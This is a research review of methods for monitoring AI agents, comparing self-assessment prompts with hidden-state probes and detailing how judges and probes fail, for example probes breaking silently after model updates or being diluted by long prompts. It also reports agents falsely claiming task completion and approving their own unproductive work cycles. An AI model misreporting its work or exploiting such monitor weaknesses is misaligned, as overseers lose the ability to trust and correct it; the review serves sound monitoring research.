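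Looking for bugs improved calibration in all three models. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between stated confidence and actual success in groups of similar estimates. It fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. But when nearly every estimate is too high, anything that lowers them all will reduce this error. Subtracting the same number from each estimate would not change AUROC, which depends only on their order.

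When GPT searched for bugs, its estimates fell by 11 points for patches that worked and 12 points for patches that failed, and its AUROC did not improve. Correcting the ordinary estimates with a formula fitted to known results reduced the calibration error to 0.01, much lower than the search for bugs did.

The other two models lowered their estimates more for bad patches than for good ones, Gemini by 18 points compared with 5 and Claude by 16 compared with 8. Gemini's AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.57 and Claude's from 0.55 to 0.64. The search for problems seems to have found real evidence, although neither difference is statistically significant. In one example, a patch that failed had added a field to a list in a single line. The ordinary reviewer gave it an 85 percent chance of being correct. The reviewer told to find problems traced the code further, saw that a later function would drop the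 field, and gave it 25 percent.

A more suspicious status prompt will produce more alarms, but not necessarily better ones. Counting how many bad runs it catches won't show whether the alarms are better.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) also found little self-knowledge in a test on data analysis. A coding agent answered yes-or-no research questions about 11 datasets on a scale from 0 to 100. It repeated each analysis 100 times with small changes that shouldn't matter, such as an added irrelevant column, and another 100 times on shuffled data that contained no real relationships. A supervising agent then read an analysis and its code and estimated how many of 100 repeat analyses would give a more positive answer. The rank correlation between these estimates and the actual shares was 0.34 on the real data and 0.18 on the shuffled data, where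 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order. Most estimates were between 30 and 70, so the supervising agent was mostly hedging. Its estimates were less informative when there was nothing to find in the data. The test was about stability rather than progress, but a monitor faces the same difficulty.

### Faults the judge could not see

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built a test in which the right answer is known for every run. A fixed script correctly handles refund requests at a simulated support desk: it verifies the customer, looks up the order, reads the refund policy, checks eligibility, issues the refund or passes the case on, and replies. Mohammadi then added a single fault to copies of correct runs and collected 300 of these, along with 100 clean runs.

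Four of the six kinds of fault leave the final reply unchanged. In these, the agent looks up the order again when it should read the policy, asks for the policy of an invented product, skips the eligibility check, or refunds the wrong amount. A judge that sees only the customer's request and the final reply can't detect any of these faults, because its input is the same with and without them. Given only that input, Qwen2.5 14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, still flagged 34 to 76 percent of the runs, depending on the kind of fault.

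The judge flagged the clean originals as often as the runs with faults. Its flags tended to depend on the situation. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full refund but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent passed the case on because the refund period had expired, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. The two faults it seemed to catch best can only occur where the customer is due a refund, so they appeared mostly in runs the judge would have flagged anyway. When Mohammadi ran the same prompt on a newer version of the software that serves the model, the apparent detection rates dropped to between 20 and 26 percent, although the judge still could not detect any of the faults.

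Paired discrimination corrects for false alarms by taking the share of faulty runs that the judge flags and subtracting the share of their clean originals that it flags. If a judge flags 60 of 100 faulty runs and 50 of the 100 clean runs they came from, its detection rate is 60 percent, but its paired discrimination is only 0.10. For the four invisible faults, the judge that saw only the reply had a paired discrimination of exactly zero.

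When the same model was shown every step and told to check each one against the written procedure, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of the 100 clean runs, for a paired discrimination of 1.00. That is impressive for a fairly small model from 2024, but the task was short and rigid, with an explicit rule for every step, and few agents have such rules. With only 100 clean runs, the true false-alarm rate could also be as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, if one run in 20 were faulty, about 40 percent of the alarms would be false.

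### Wording a status prompt

The two judges differed in both their input and their task, so Mohammadi also tested the other combinations. A judge given every step but asked only whether the reply was a good answer had a paired discrimination of 0.69 on the four faults. No instruction helped when the judge was not given the steps.

The instruction mattered most for the fault that looks most like a loop, a second lookup of the same order. The judge flagged all 50 runs with this fault when asked to check each step, but only 6 when asked about the reply, even though its input included the repeated call. Both prompts listed the possible faults and gave a repeated order lookup as an example, so mentioning the fault was not enough. The example may still have helped the judge when it checked each step, and a real status prompt can't describe every loop in advance.

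The judge still missed faults when it checked each step. In another kind of fault, the agent handled the refund correctly but added an invented promise to its reply, such as that a courier would collect the item the next morning. The judge caught 9 of 50 such runs. These were all 8 runs that contained the same sentence about a voucher, and only 1 of the 42 with other promises. In 11 of the 41 runs it missed, the judge quoted the invented sentence in its reasoning and accepted it.

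The phrase "cognitive state" in Khan and Khan's status prompt doesn't specify what the model should examine. A more specific request, based on their definition of an agent that is on track, might be "For each recent step, name what it added that earlier steps lacked." The judge prompt in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) similarly asks GPT-5.4 to compare each turn with earlier ones and score it from 0 for progress to 1 for a copy of an earlier failed action. Scoring starts with the second turn because the first has no earlier turn to compare with.

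Specific questions take longer to answer. Mohammadi's step-checking judge used an average of 391 tokens per verdict, about five times Khan and Khan's cap of 80. It is not known whether a shorter check would work as well. A developer could test this by taking 100 windows of three healthy steps, replacing the last step of each with a repeat of an earlier one, and running the status prompt on both versions. A useful wording would flag far more of the altered windows than the originals, for example 90 compared with 5.

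This worry is realistic for small models. Given the step-checking prompt, Llama 3.1 8B flagged 397 of the 400 runs, including every clean one. It detected 99 percent of the faulty runs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of faults caught with the share of alarms that are correct, still reached 0.85 because three-quarters of the runs were faulty. Khan and Khan's agent also runs on a small model, though a much newer one, and testing a single older model with a single prompt can't establish whether the model's size or the prompt's wording caused it to flag nearly every run.

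Asking several times and taking the majority answer did not help either. Mohammadi asked the 14B model for three verdicts on each run. The majority missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and all three verdicts were wrong in 32 of those 42 cases.

### Agreement with human labels

Inserted faults come with exact labels but may differ from the mistakes agents really make. Other studies compare a model's judgments with those of people who read real runs. Of these, *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant to monitoring because its labels cover progress at every step. It collected over 67,000 human labels on runs in which agents operated a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Each task has about nine subgoals that depend on one another. For every step, annotators recorded which subgoal it aimed at, whether that subgoal was possible, whether the step made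 progress, and whether it completed the subgoal.

The best judge was GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The scores below are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so the rarer answer counts as much as the more common one. The human scores come from a second person who labeled the same runs independently.

| Question about a step | GPT-5.6 Sol | Human |
|---|---|---|
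| Which subgoal does it aim at? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
| Is the subgoal possible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |
| Does the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Does it complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |

The model is nearly as good as a person at recognizing that something is finished, but much worse at judging whether a step makes progress. A monitor for degraded reasoning has to make the second, harder judgment. The cheapest model in the family, GPT-5.6 Luna, scored between 46 and 54 on progress, depending on the reasoning setting. A judge that always gave the more common answer would score just under 50.

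More reasoning did not help in every respect. Human annotators considered the subgoal impossible in 15.3 percent of cases, while Sol did so in 9.7 percent with reasoning off and 5.1 percent at the highest setting. A judge that misses impossible subgoals can fail to notice that an agent is stuck, for example when the agent keeps trying to select a menu option that doesn't exist.

Part of the gap arises because people can reasonably disagree about what counts as progress, for example when a step adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug. The annotators agreed less on progress and feasibility than on completion, although their agreement was still high. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI research agents, annotators also found it easier to agree on failures that leave a concrete trace, such as code that contradicts the report, than on failures in the agent's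 reasoning. The judge in Wang and colleagues' test also had an advantage over a live monitor. It read the whole run at once, so it could use what happened after a step to judge whether the step had been useful.

Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure in *AutoRAS*. They use a language model to check the logs of multi-agent systems for nine types of failure, including unnecessary repetition, lost context and drifting off the task. To validate this method, they labeled 100 runs by hand for all nine types, giving 900 yes-or-no labels. GPT-4o-mini, an inexpensive model from 2024, matched 94.9 percent of them, and three newer models matched 96.2 to 96.6 percent.

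Most failure types are absent from most runs, so a model could match many of these labels by always answering "no". Yue and colleagues report accuracy for the validation but not the share of labels that were "yes". In another experiment, they replaced the monitor with random guesses that marked each type as present 11 percent of the time, or about one type per run. If that reflects the real share, 99 of the 900 labels were "yes", and a monitor that never reported a failure would have been right 89 percent of the time.

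GPT-4o-mini made 46 errors, compared with 99 for the silent monitor. If half of GPT-4o-mini's errors were misses, it found 76 of the 99 failures, or 77 percent. If all of them were misses, it found only 53. The silent monitor would have matched GPT-4o-mini's accuracy if just 5 percent of the labels had been "yes". So GPT-4o-mini probably does detect failures, but its accuracy of 95 percent gives little indication of how many.

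Cohen's kappa is a better measure for such data because it subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. With 11 percent "yes" labels and evenly split errors, GPT-4o-mini's kappa would be about 0.74, close to the results of similar tests. One such test involved MAST, the list of failure types on which the AutoRAS monitor draws. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) reports that the model that labels failures for MAST agreed with experts 94 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), a model that audits medical agents reached a kappa of 0.73 against the majority view of three medical experts. Its kappa was highest, at 0.95, where it could check the failure directly, for example whether an agent's assigned specialty fitted the question.

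### Its own work or another model's

In most of these comparisons with human labels, the model judged other models' work. A self-assessment monitor judges its own work, and a model might rate text that resembles its own writing more leniently.

Kaddour and colleagues tested whether models favor their own patches, using 25 patches per condition. Both judges rated GPT's patches about 20 points higher than Gemini's. GPT gave its own patches an average of 74 percent and Gemini's 51 percent, while Gemini gave GPT's patches 91 percent and its own 72 percent. The simplest explanation is that GPT's patches were more convincing to both judges, and they did succeed more often in the main experiment. Every average was far too high, even when the judge was rating the other model's patches, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the overconfidence.

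Wang and colleagues were reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol, the judge for their benchmark, ranked itself below four Claude models. This is weak evidence that the judge did not favor itself, since an unbiased judge might have ranked it even lower. Such bias could also affect Khan and Khan's results, because their agent's model scores the quality of its own output.

In a small test on real runs, Mohammadi had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund requests and then judge its own runs. A rule-based checker found 13 failures, and in all of them the agent had stopped too early. When told to check each step, the model flagged 6 of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 early stops that Mohammadi had inserted. In the inserted stops, the agent replied that it was still looking into the case, while the seven failures it missed all ended in a reply that sounded like a resolution, so the lower rate doesn't prove that the model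 was lenient towards itself. But a model's own failures may well look fine to it, because it might have continued if they had looked wrong.

Small agents that operate a computer have the same weakness. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) had Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that can run locally, check its own work whenever it declared a task finished. It rejected only about 15 percent of the unfinished tasks, by a rough task-level measure. When the agent wrote itself a short progress note after every step, it succeeded on 33.3 percent of tasks in a single trial, compared with an average of 35.3 percent without the notes.

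*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) reports on agents that ran a consumer web service for about six weeks and judged for themselves whether each work cycle had succeeded. They approved all 57 cycles they evaluated, while visits, sign-ups and payments were flat or zero. The agents recognized the stagnation, but a cycle counted as successful if it produced a new analysis, and an analysis of the stagnation qualified. When an outside check on real results replaced the self-assessment, the agents shifted from writing analyses to releasing changes in the next cycles. This is a single case without a control group, but the criterion would probably have misled an accurate judge as well.

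### Noticing a loop

Models can sometimes recognize a simple loop. The link-clicking models in *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* usually acknowledged in their reasoning that they were repeating a loop, and Mohammadi's step-checking judge detected every repeated order lookup.

Its record on its own runs is less encouraging. The model flagged four of the 47 runs that the rule-based checker passed, and each of the four contained a repeated call. But in 25 of the 47 runs, the agent had handed the same case to a human more than once, so the model accepted at least 21 runs with a repeated action. It was looking for breaches of a procedure that doesn't forbid such repeats, and it might have caught more of them if the prompt had asked about loops.

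It is hard to find tests that compare a model's labels of its own loops with labels from a human or a rule. The AutoRAS monitor has a category for repeated steps, but its accuracy figure combines all nine categories. Lee and Choi doubt that small models can identify loops on their own. In their system, a simple rule flags a possible loop, and the model then decides whether the agent is stuck or has a good reason to repeat itself.

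The best available evidence for the newest models comes from Wang and colleagues, who counted the steps that agents spent on subgoals that human annotators had found impossible. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each, GPT-5.6 Sol spent 17.8, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8. Although Opus 5 gave up soonest, it once spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to its goal.

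## How a hidden-state probe is built and read

Khan and Khan's other monitor, the probe, turns the model's hidden states into one score for each step it checks, and a score above 0.55 raises an alarm.

### From hidden states to an alarm

While Gemma 4 E4B writes a response, the program saves the hidden states of all 42 layers. In the numbering that *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes, layer 0 holds each token's vector before any processing, so layer 28 is the output of the 28th layer. Khan and Khan take the layer-28 vectors of the last ten tokens, roughly the last seven or eight words of the response, and average them:

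*x* = (*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *h*₁₀) / 10

Each *h* is a list of 2,560 numbers, and so is the average *x*. With the learned weights *w* and a constant *b*, logistic regression turns *x* into a sum *z* and then into a score *s*:

*z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₂₅₆₀*x*₂₅₆₀ + *b*

*s* = 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ᶻ)

The score exceeds 0.55 whenever *z* exceeds about 0.20.

For example, suppose each hidden state has only three numbers and the probe averages the hidden states of three tokens. Training has produced the weights 1.5, −0.8 and 2.0 and the constant 0.1.

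| Token | Hidden state | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third from last | (1.0, 0.4, 0.2) | 1.68 | 0.84 |
| Second from last | (0.8, 0.2, 0.0) | 1.14 | 0.76 |
| Last | (0.0, 0.9, −0.5) | −1.62 | 0.17 |
| Average of the three | (0.6, 0.5, −0.1) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

For the average, *z* = 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.5 + 2.0 × (−0.1) + 0.1 = 0.40. The score is 0.60, so the program raises an alarm.

Training adjusts the probe's weights to give high scores to steps labeled "degraded" and low scores to steps labeled "on track", with a penalty on large weights. Khan and Khan had 35 labeled steps, 10 degraded and 25 on track. They balanced the two classes by making each degraded step count 2.5 times as much as an on-track one, which pushes the scores up. If the probe were otherwise well calibrated, a score of 0.55 would mean about a 33 percent chance of degradation, not 55 percent, for steps with the same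 mix as the training data.

A probe with 2,560 weights and only 35 training examples can separate almost any set of labels, including random ones. As expected, Khan and Khan's probes reached an AUROC of 1.000 on their own training data at every layer they tried. Only a score on steps the probe has not trained on is informative. Cross-validation provides such a score by splitting the data into parts (folds), training on all but one, testing on the one left out, and repeating until every fold has been tested. As a control, *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) also trains probes on shuffled labels and on random noise. A sound procedure should give these control probes an AUROC near 0.5.

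### Which tokens to read

In the small example, averaging triggers an alarm, but the last token alone would have scored only 0.17. The highest-scoring token would have given 0.84. Researchers use all three rules and normally train the weights for the rule they choose.

Only the last token's hidden state can reflect the whole response, because a hidden state never draws on later tokens. Averaging uses every token but dilutes a signal that appears in just a few of them. Taking the maximum keeps such a signal but is more sensitive to outliers. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes these trade-offs and found that no method was best overall. In its tests on text about companies' environmental, social and governance records, the last token worked best for the environmental task and the maximum for the other two.

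For agent steps, averaging the hidden states of all tokens has done better than using only the last token's. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses hidden states to find the step at which a run went wrong. On one dataset, its basic method picked the right step 39 percent of the time with averaging and 29 percent with the last token. On another dataset, the two tied. The paper attributes the last token's weaker result to its state mostly reflecting what comes next. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) also reports clearly worse results with the last token. It notes that errors often appear in the middle of a step, such as in the reasoning or a tool call's arguments.

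Khan and Khan's ten-token window smooths out the quirks of a single token, but it covers only the end of the response. If an agent ends every step with the same phrase, most of the ten vectors will come from that phrase, and the probe has to rely on whatever information about the earlier text they still carry.

Probe weights trained for one way of reading tokens may not suit another. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted weights at the last token, applied them to every token and took the maximum score. This was worse than reading only the last token in all six comparisons, by up to 0.10 AUROC. The experiment never fitted weights on all the tokens, so it doesn't show that taking the maximum is itself a worse method.

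A probe can also learn which tokens matter. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attention probe that uses a second set of learned weights to rate each token, then takes a weighted average. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found attention probes consistently worse than plain averaging when one class was rare, possibly because a few rare examples provide little signal for learning which tokens to attend to. Khan and Khan had ten degraded examples, so they were probably right to use a fixed rule instead of learned token weights.

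### Choosing a layer

Khan and Khan trained a separate probe at each of four layers. In cross-validation, the probes had AUROCs of 0.78 at layer 20, 0.84 at layer 28, and 0.72 at both layers 34 and 40. Khan and Khan chose layer 28 because its probe scored highest, and they reported 0.84 as their strongest probe result.

The highest of several noisy measurements tends to be too high. With 10 degraded and 25 on-track examples, an AUROC of around 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.10. If all four layers had a true AUROC of 0.75 and their errors were independent, the best of the four would still score about 0.85 on average. The layers share the same 35 steps, so their errors partly coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, the best would average about 0.82. The differences between the four layers are therefore consistent with layer 28 being no better than the others.

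The remedy is to choose the layer on one set of data and measure accuracy on another. When examples are few, researchers can use nested cross-validation. They split the data into parts, set one part aside, choose a layer by cross-validation on the rest, and then score that layer on the part they set aside. They repeat this for each part.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured the bias from choosing a layer on test data in models of brain recordings. Across 36 combinations of model and dataset, choosing the layer on separate validation data instead lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by 0.191 in the worst case. In nine of the 36, a middle layer appeared to beat the model's final output only because it had been chosen on the test data. The bias isn't always noticeable, however. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) compared nested with ordinary cross-validation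 for two language models, varying the number of dimensions the probe used rather than the layer. The ordinary scores were 0.005 higher for one model and 0.026 lower for the other.

A probe's score can also be inflated when steps from the same run are split between training and test data. If step 5 is in the training data and step 6 is in the test data, the probe can do well by recognizing the run. Khan and Khan collected eight steps per task, so many of their 35 examples are neighbors that share a topic and much of their wording. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* prevents this problem by keeping all runs of a task in the same fold. Khan and Khan don't mention such grouping.

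Even a careful choice of layer may not be stable. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) built a probe to detect agents that falsely report completing a task, and they chose its layer using only validation data. When they repeated the procedure for Qwen3-14B with three random seeds, they got layers 23, 14 and 31.

### One step, several steps or a running sum

Khan and Khan's probe scores each checked step separately, so it can't compare a step's ten vectors with those from an earlier step. The hidden states do draw on the agent's prompt, which contains the recent steps, but the ten vectors may carry little of this history.

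Xu and colleagues make that comparison possible by joining three vectors into one long input. These come from the first step, from an average of the latest few steps, and from the current step. The average gives more weight to later steps. With three steps of context, for example, the input at step 6 contains

[*h*₁ ; (1*h*₃ + 2*h*₄ + 3*h*₅) / 6 ; *h*₆]

where *h*₆ is the vector from step 6. Each vector comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model starts to write the step. Leaving out the first step lowered the F1 score by 6 to 11 points, depending on the model, whereas leaving out the recent average lowered it by less than two. The first step probably helps because it reflects what the user originally asked for. A probe for drift could use the same reference point, although nobody has shown that it would help there. The longer input also needs more training data. For Gemma 4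 E4B, it would hold 7,680 numbers.

*Doomed from the Start* (Ruan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate probe for each of an agent's first six rounds to predict whether the run will fail. Each probe reads one hidden-state vector, at the final token of that round's action, and trains only on runs still going at that point. Its weights can therefore adapt to the signs of failure in that round.

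Another way to use several scores is to add them up. Duan and colleagues, whose LoopBench appeared earlier, score every sentence of a reasoning trace with a linear probe and pass the scores to CUSUM (cumulative sum), a standard method for detecting a change in a series of measurements. If *x* is now the score of sentence *i* (the *z* of the earlier formula), the running sum *S* is

*Sᵢ* = max(0, *Sᵢ*₋₁ + *xᵢ* − *r*)

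The reference value *r* is the average score in normal traces. Scores above *r* raise a running sum and scores below *r* lower it, but the sum never falls below zero. The detector raises an alarm when the sum stays above a threshold *h* for *p* sentences in a row.

With *r* = 0.1, *h* = 1.0 and *p* = 2, a trace might look like this:

| Sentence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
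| Score | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Running sum | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.6 |

The alarm goes off at sentence 6. A detector that judged each sentence separately, with Khan and Khan's limit of *z* = 0.20, would have gone off at sentence 1, even though the next sentence looked normal. CUSUM can also detect a weak but lasting change. If every sentence scored 0.18, none would cross the limit of 0.20, but the running sum would grow by 0.08 with each sentence and trigger an alarm at sentence 14.

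When Duan and colleagues required the cumulative sum (CUSUM) to stay high for several sentences instead of one, false alarms fell from 40–62 percent of normal traces to 24–34 percent, but the share of loops caught in advance also fell, by 6 to 14 percentage points. CUSUM also needs a long series of scores, and Khan and Khan's main runs were so short that they would have given it only three.

### Where the labels come from

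A probe learns whatever its labels record. People can label runs by reading them, as Xu and colleagues did. They made this easier by running agents in environments where some tasks were impossible, so that a reader only had to check whether the final report claimed success. Their dataset has 3,210 runs, 940 of them with a false report. Labeling single steps takes closer reading, and one label is often much rarer than the other. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026), exactly one step in each transcript is marked as failing, so training gives these rare steps extra weight.

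Task outcomes are easier to obtain as labels because a program can often check them. Ruan and colleagues collected 800 runs for each combination of model and environment and labeled every round with the run's final result. Such labels suit a probe meant to predict failure, but they are a crude measure of degraded reasoning. If an agent works well for five steps and then drifts until it runs out of time, the five good steps are also labeled failures. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) instead labels each step as a success or failure using a calibrated reward score.

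Repeated continuations measure how much a stretch of work helped. A researcher restores the agent to its state after step 4, lets it finish the task ten times, and then does the same from its state after step 6. If seven of the ten continuations from step 4 succeed but only two from step 6 do, something in steps 5 and 6 probably did harm. The method takes a lot of compute, and it works only if the researcher can restore the files and tools as well as the text. Ten continuations give only a rough estimate. For two successes out of ten, the standard error is about 13 percentage points.

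*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) applies a related method to written reasoning. It alters a partial trace from a correctly solved problem, lets the model continue, and trains a probe to predict outcomes such as whether the continuation carries an introduced error forward. Claude Haiku labeled the 21,238 continuations, so the labels also depend partly on a model's judgment.

Khan and Khan labeled steps using only a model's judgment. They ran the self-assessment monitor after every step and combined LOOPING, DRIFTING and STUCK into one label, "degraded". This method requires no annotators or finished runs and labels every step for which the monitor gives a readable reply, but the labels may be wrong.

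### What a probe inherits from its judge

Suppose the judge flags 70 percent of degraded steps (its sensitivity) and passes 90 percent of healthy ones (its specificity). In 1,000 steps, 100 of them degraded, it flags 70 degraded steps and 90 healthy ones. A probe that copies this judge perfectly makes the same 160 flags, so it misses the same 30 degraded steps, and 56 percent of its flags are false.

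If a researcher tests this probe against the judge's labels, the test will reveal none of these errors. The table also includes a second probe, which is always right about the agent's true state.

| | AUROC against the judge | AUROC against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Probe that copies the judge | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Probe that is always right | 0.70 | 1.00 |

Testing against the judge ranks the two probes in the wrong order, because the probe that is always right loses points wherever the judge is wrong. Khan and Khan's AUROC of 0.84 likewise measures how well the probe agrees with the self-assessment monitor on steps it wasn't trained on, so it can't show which monitor detects degraded reasoning better. Showing that would require steps with independent labels, though a small set would be enough.

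However, a probe doesn't have to copy its judge's mistakes. Suppose the judge labels 70 percent of degraded steps and 10 percent of healthy steps "degraded", and its errors are random and unrelated to the hidden states. A probe without class weights can't predict the individual errors, so with enough data it learns to score degraded steps near 0.7 and healthy steps near 0.1. Any alarm threshold between these values, including 0.55, would separate the two groups, making the probe more accurate than the judge that trained it.

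Systematic errors do not average out in this way. For example, if the status prompt leaves out the task, the judge may label most drifting steps "on track". The probe then learns to classify drift as healthy, and more labels from the same judge reinforce the error. Mohammadi's test suggests that such errors are common, because a model that judged the same run three times often missed the same invented promise each time.

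Even random errors average out only with a lot of data. If Khan and Khan's judge had the error rates in this example, about two of its ten "degraded" labels and three of its 25 "on track" labels would be wrong. A probe with 2,560 weights can fit those mistakes.

### Failures without an error message

A probe has no reply to parse, so it can't produce a parse failure, but that also makes its failures harder to notice. A program can count unreadable status reports and warn someone when they become frequent, whereas a broken probe may just stop flagging problems.

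One cause is a new version of the model, which may still compute vectors of the same length but can produce different numbers for the same kind of step. In the small example, suppose an update adds 0.5 to *z* for every step. A healthy step that used to have a *z* of −0.1 now has 0.4 and sets off an alarm. The AUROC stays the same because the update doesn't change how the steps rank by *z*.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect with probes that detect harmful requests. They set the alarm threshold so that the probe flagged 1 percent of harmless requests, then replaced the model with a related release and left the probe unchanged. Across 18 cases, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the largest increase in the false-alarm rate was from 1.01 to 15.12 percent. The rate at least doubled in ten cases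 and fell by at least half in one. That last case is the most dangerous, because the probe's detection rate also dropped, from 74 to 37 percent.

Whether a probe still works after a model is updated depends on the kind of update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Evan Duan (2026) kept probes fixed while changing two models in twelve ways. Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, lowered the probes' AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 2 percent of cases. LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, did so in 43 percent. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the information was still in the hidden states but in a different form.

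In a targeted test, Evan Duan also repaired all 111 damaged probes by translating the new hidden states back into the old form, which required no new labels. Shire and Kim found that this kind of repair preserves the AUROC but often leaves the false-alarm rate wrong. The rate was off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests with one way of fitting the translation, and in 13 of the 27 with another.

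A change of chat template can have similar effects. The template is the set of markers that a program places around each message to show who is speaking. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026), the token position that the probe reads varies with the template. If a new template added four markers to the end of each response and the program counted them as part of it, they would fill four of the ten positions in Khan and Khan's average. The layout of the prompt can also mislead a probe. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) describes a probe meant to tell tests from real use. It misclassified 94.5 percent of real-use prompts when they were laid out like benchmark questions.

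Longer inputs are a third cause. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on short prompts to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 14 percent of short attacks but 99 percent of attacks hidden in very long prompts, where the few relevant tokens barely affected the average. It flagged only 0.5 percent of harmless long prompts, so monitoring false alarms would not have revealed the problem. Using the highest token score avoids this dilution, but each additional token can trigger a false alarm, and one such probe flagged 44 percent of harmless long prompts. A rule that averages over ten neighboring tokens at a time and takes the highest average missed 3 percent of long attacks and flagged 1.2 percent of harmless long prompts.

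Khan and Khan's average always covers ten tokens, so a long response can't dilute it in the same way. Their probe could still fail on long runs, because hidden states depend on everything the model has read so far and the probe's training examples come from runs of only eight steps.

Developers can catch some of these failures by keeping a set of known healthy steps and rescoring them after every change. Shire and Kim tested a check that estimates the new false-alarm rate from such a set. It flagged 92 percent of the cases in which the rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2 percent for a check based on AUROC, and it correctly passed 90 percent of the others. Because the check uses only healthy steps, developers also need stored examples of degraded steps to test whether the probe still detects them.

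### Access to the model's internals

A self-assessment monitor works with any model that accepts a prompt, but a probe needs access to the model's hidden states. Open models such as Gemma allow this if the software running them exposes the states. Companies with closed models can build probes for their own systems. Google, for example, runs probes on Gemini that were informed by the findings of Kramár and colleagues. Customers of these companies usually receive only text and sometimes the probabilities of the chosen tokens.

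Ruan and colleagues also tested a monitor that uses data available to a customer: the probabilities of the agent's tokens, the length of its output and of the record so far, and the number of earlier rounds in which a tool returned an error message. This monitor was consistently worse than the probe at predicting failure, and adding its data to the probe did not improve the predictions.

Another option is to give the agent's transcript to an open model and probe that model instead. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* reports that this substitution reduces accuracy only slightly. But it requires extra computation, because the second model has to process the whole transcript. The hidden states also reflect how the second model processes the agent's steps, and they may lack information that the agent's own model computed but didn't write in the transcript.

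## What hidden-state probes detect, and what they pick up instead

Probes detect loops almost perfectly, but loops are also the easiest kind of degraded reasoning to find without a probe. Predicting that a run will eventually fail would be more useful. Published AUROCs for these predictions are often high too, but much of a high score can come from detecting that the agent's task is hard.

### Loops already under way

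Duan and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish hidden states inside a loop from those in normal reasoning. They tried a linear probe, a support vector machine and a small neural network on two models, Qwen3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. The AUROCs ranged from 0.996 to 1.000, and the linear probe did about as well as the others.

The two groups are easy to separate because a model's internal state changes abruptly when it starts to loop. The team compared the hidden states of the same token, such as the "But" at the start of a repeated sentence, across rounds of the loop. After several rounds, the states were almost identical. The model also gave each next token a probability close to 1 as soon as the repetition began, so a monitor with access only to token probabilities could probably detect the change too.

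Text matching can also detect loops. Duan and colleagues labeled outputs as loops by counting repeated text. For loops of digits, for example, the repeated stretch had to be longer than 500 tokens. A program that applies the same count reproduces these labels exactly without reading hidden states, so a probe adds little once a loop is under way. A probe could still help by recognizing loops that change their wording or by warning before the repetition starts.

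### Warnings before the text repeats

Before a model starts repeating whole statements, it usually reaches an impasse and writes more and more sentences that begin with "Wait", "But" or "Maybe" and retry the same idea in different words. The linear probe's scores rise during this period, and the running-sum detector from the previous section uses that rise to trigger an alarm. Duan and colleagues use this detector only for loops of statements, since long runs of repeating digits can be a legitimate part of a calculation.

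They tested the detector on eight open reasoning models, with at least 50 looping and 50 normal traces for each. Depending on the model, it raised an alarm before the repetition in 64 to 76 percent of looping traces, with false-alarm rates of 24 to 34 percent. These early alarms came an average of 37 to 51 sentences, or about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens, before the repetition.

Some of these successes may be luck, because an alarm counted as a success if it came at any time before the repetition. Averaged over the eight models, the detector went off in 73 percent of looping traces and 29 percent of normal ones. If looping traces are as prone to chance alarms as normal traces, the detector would have gone off in 29 percent of them by chance. Chance alarms can come very early, which would also lengthen the average lead time.

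False alarms matter more where loops are rare. Half of each test set consisted of loops, and the problems came from a benchmark designed to cause loops. If only 5 percent of traces looped, 1,000 traces would contain 50 loops, of which the detector would catch about 37. It would also flag about 276 of the 950 normal traces, so only 12 percent of its alarms would be correct.

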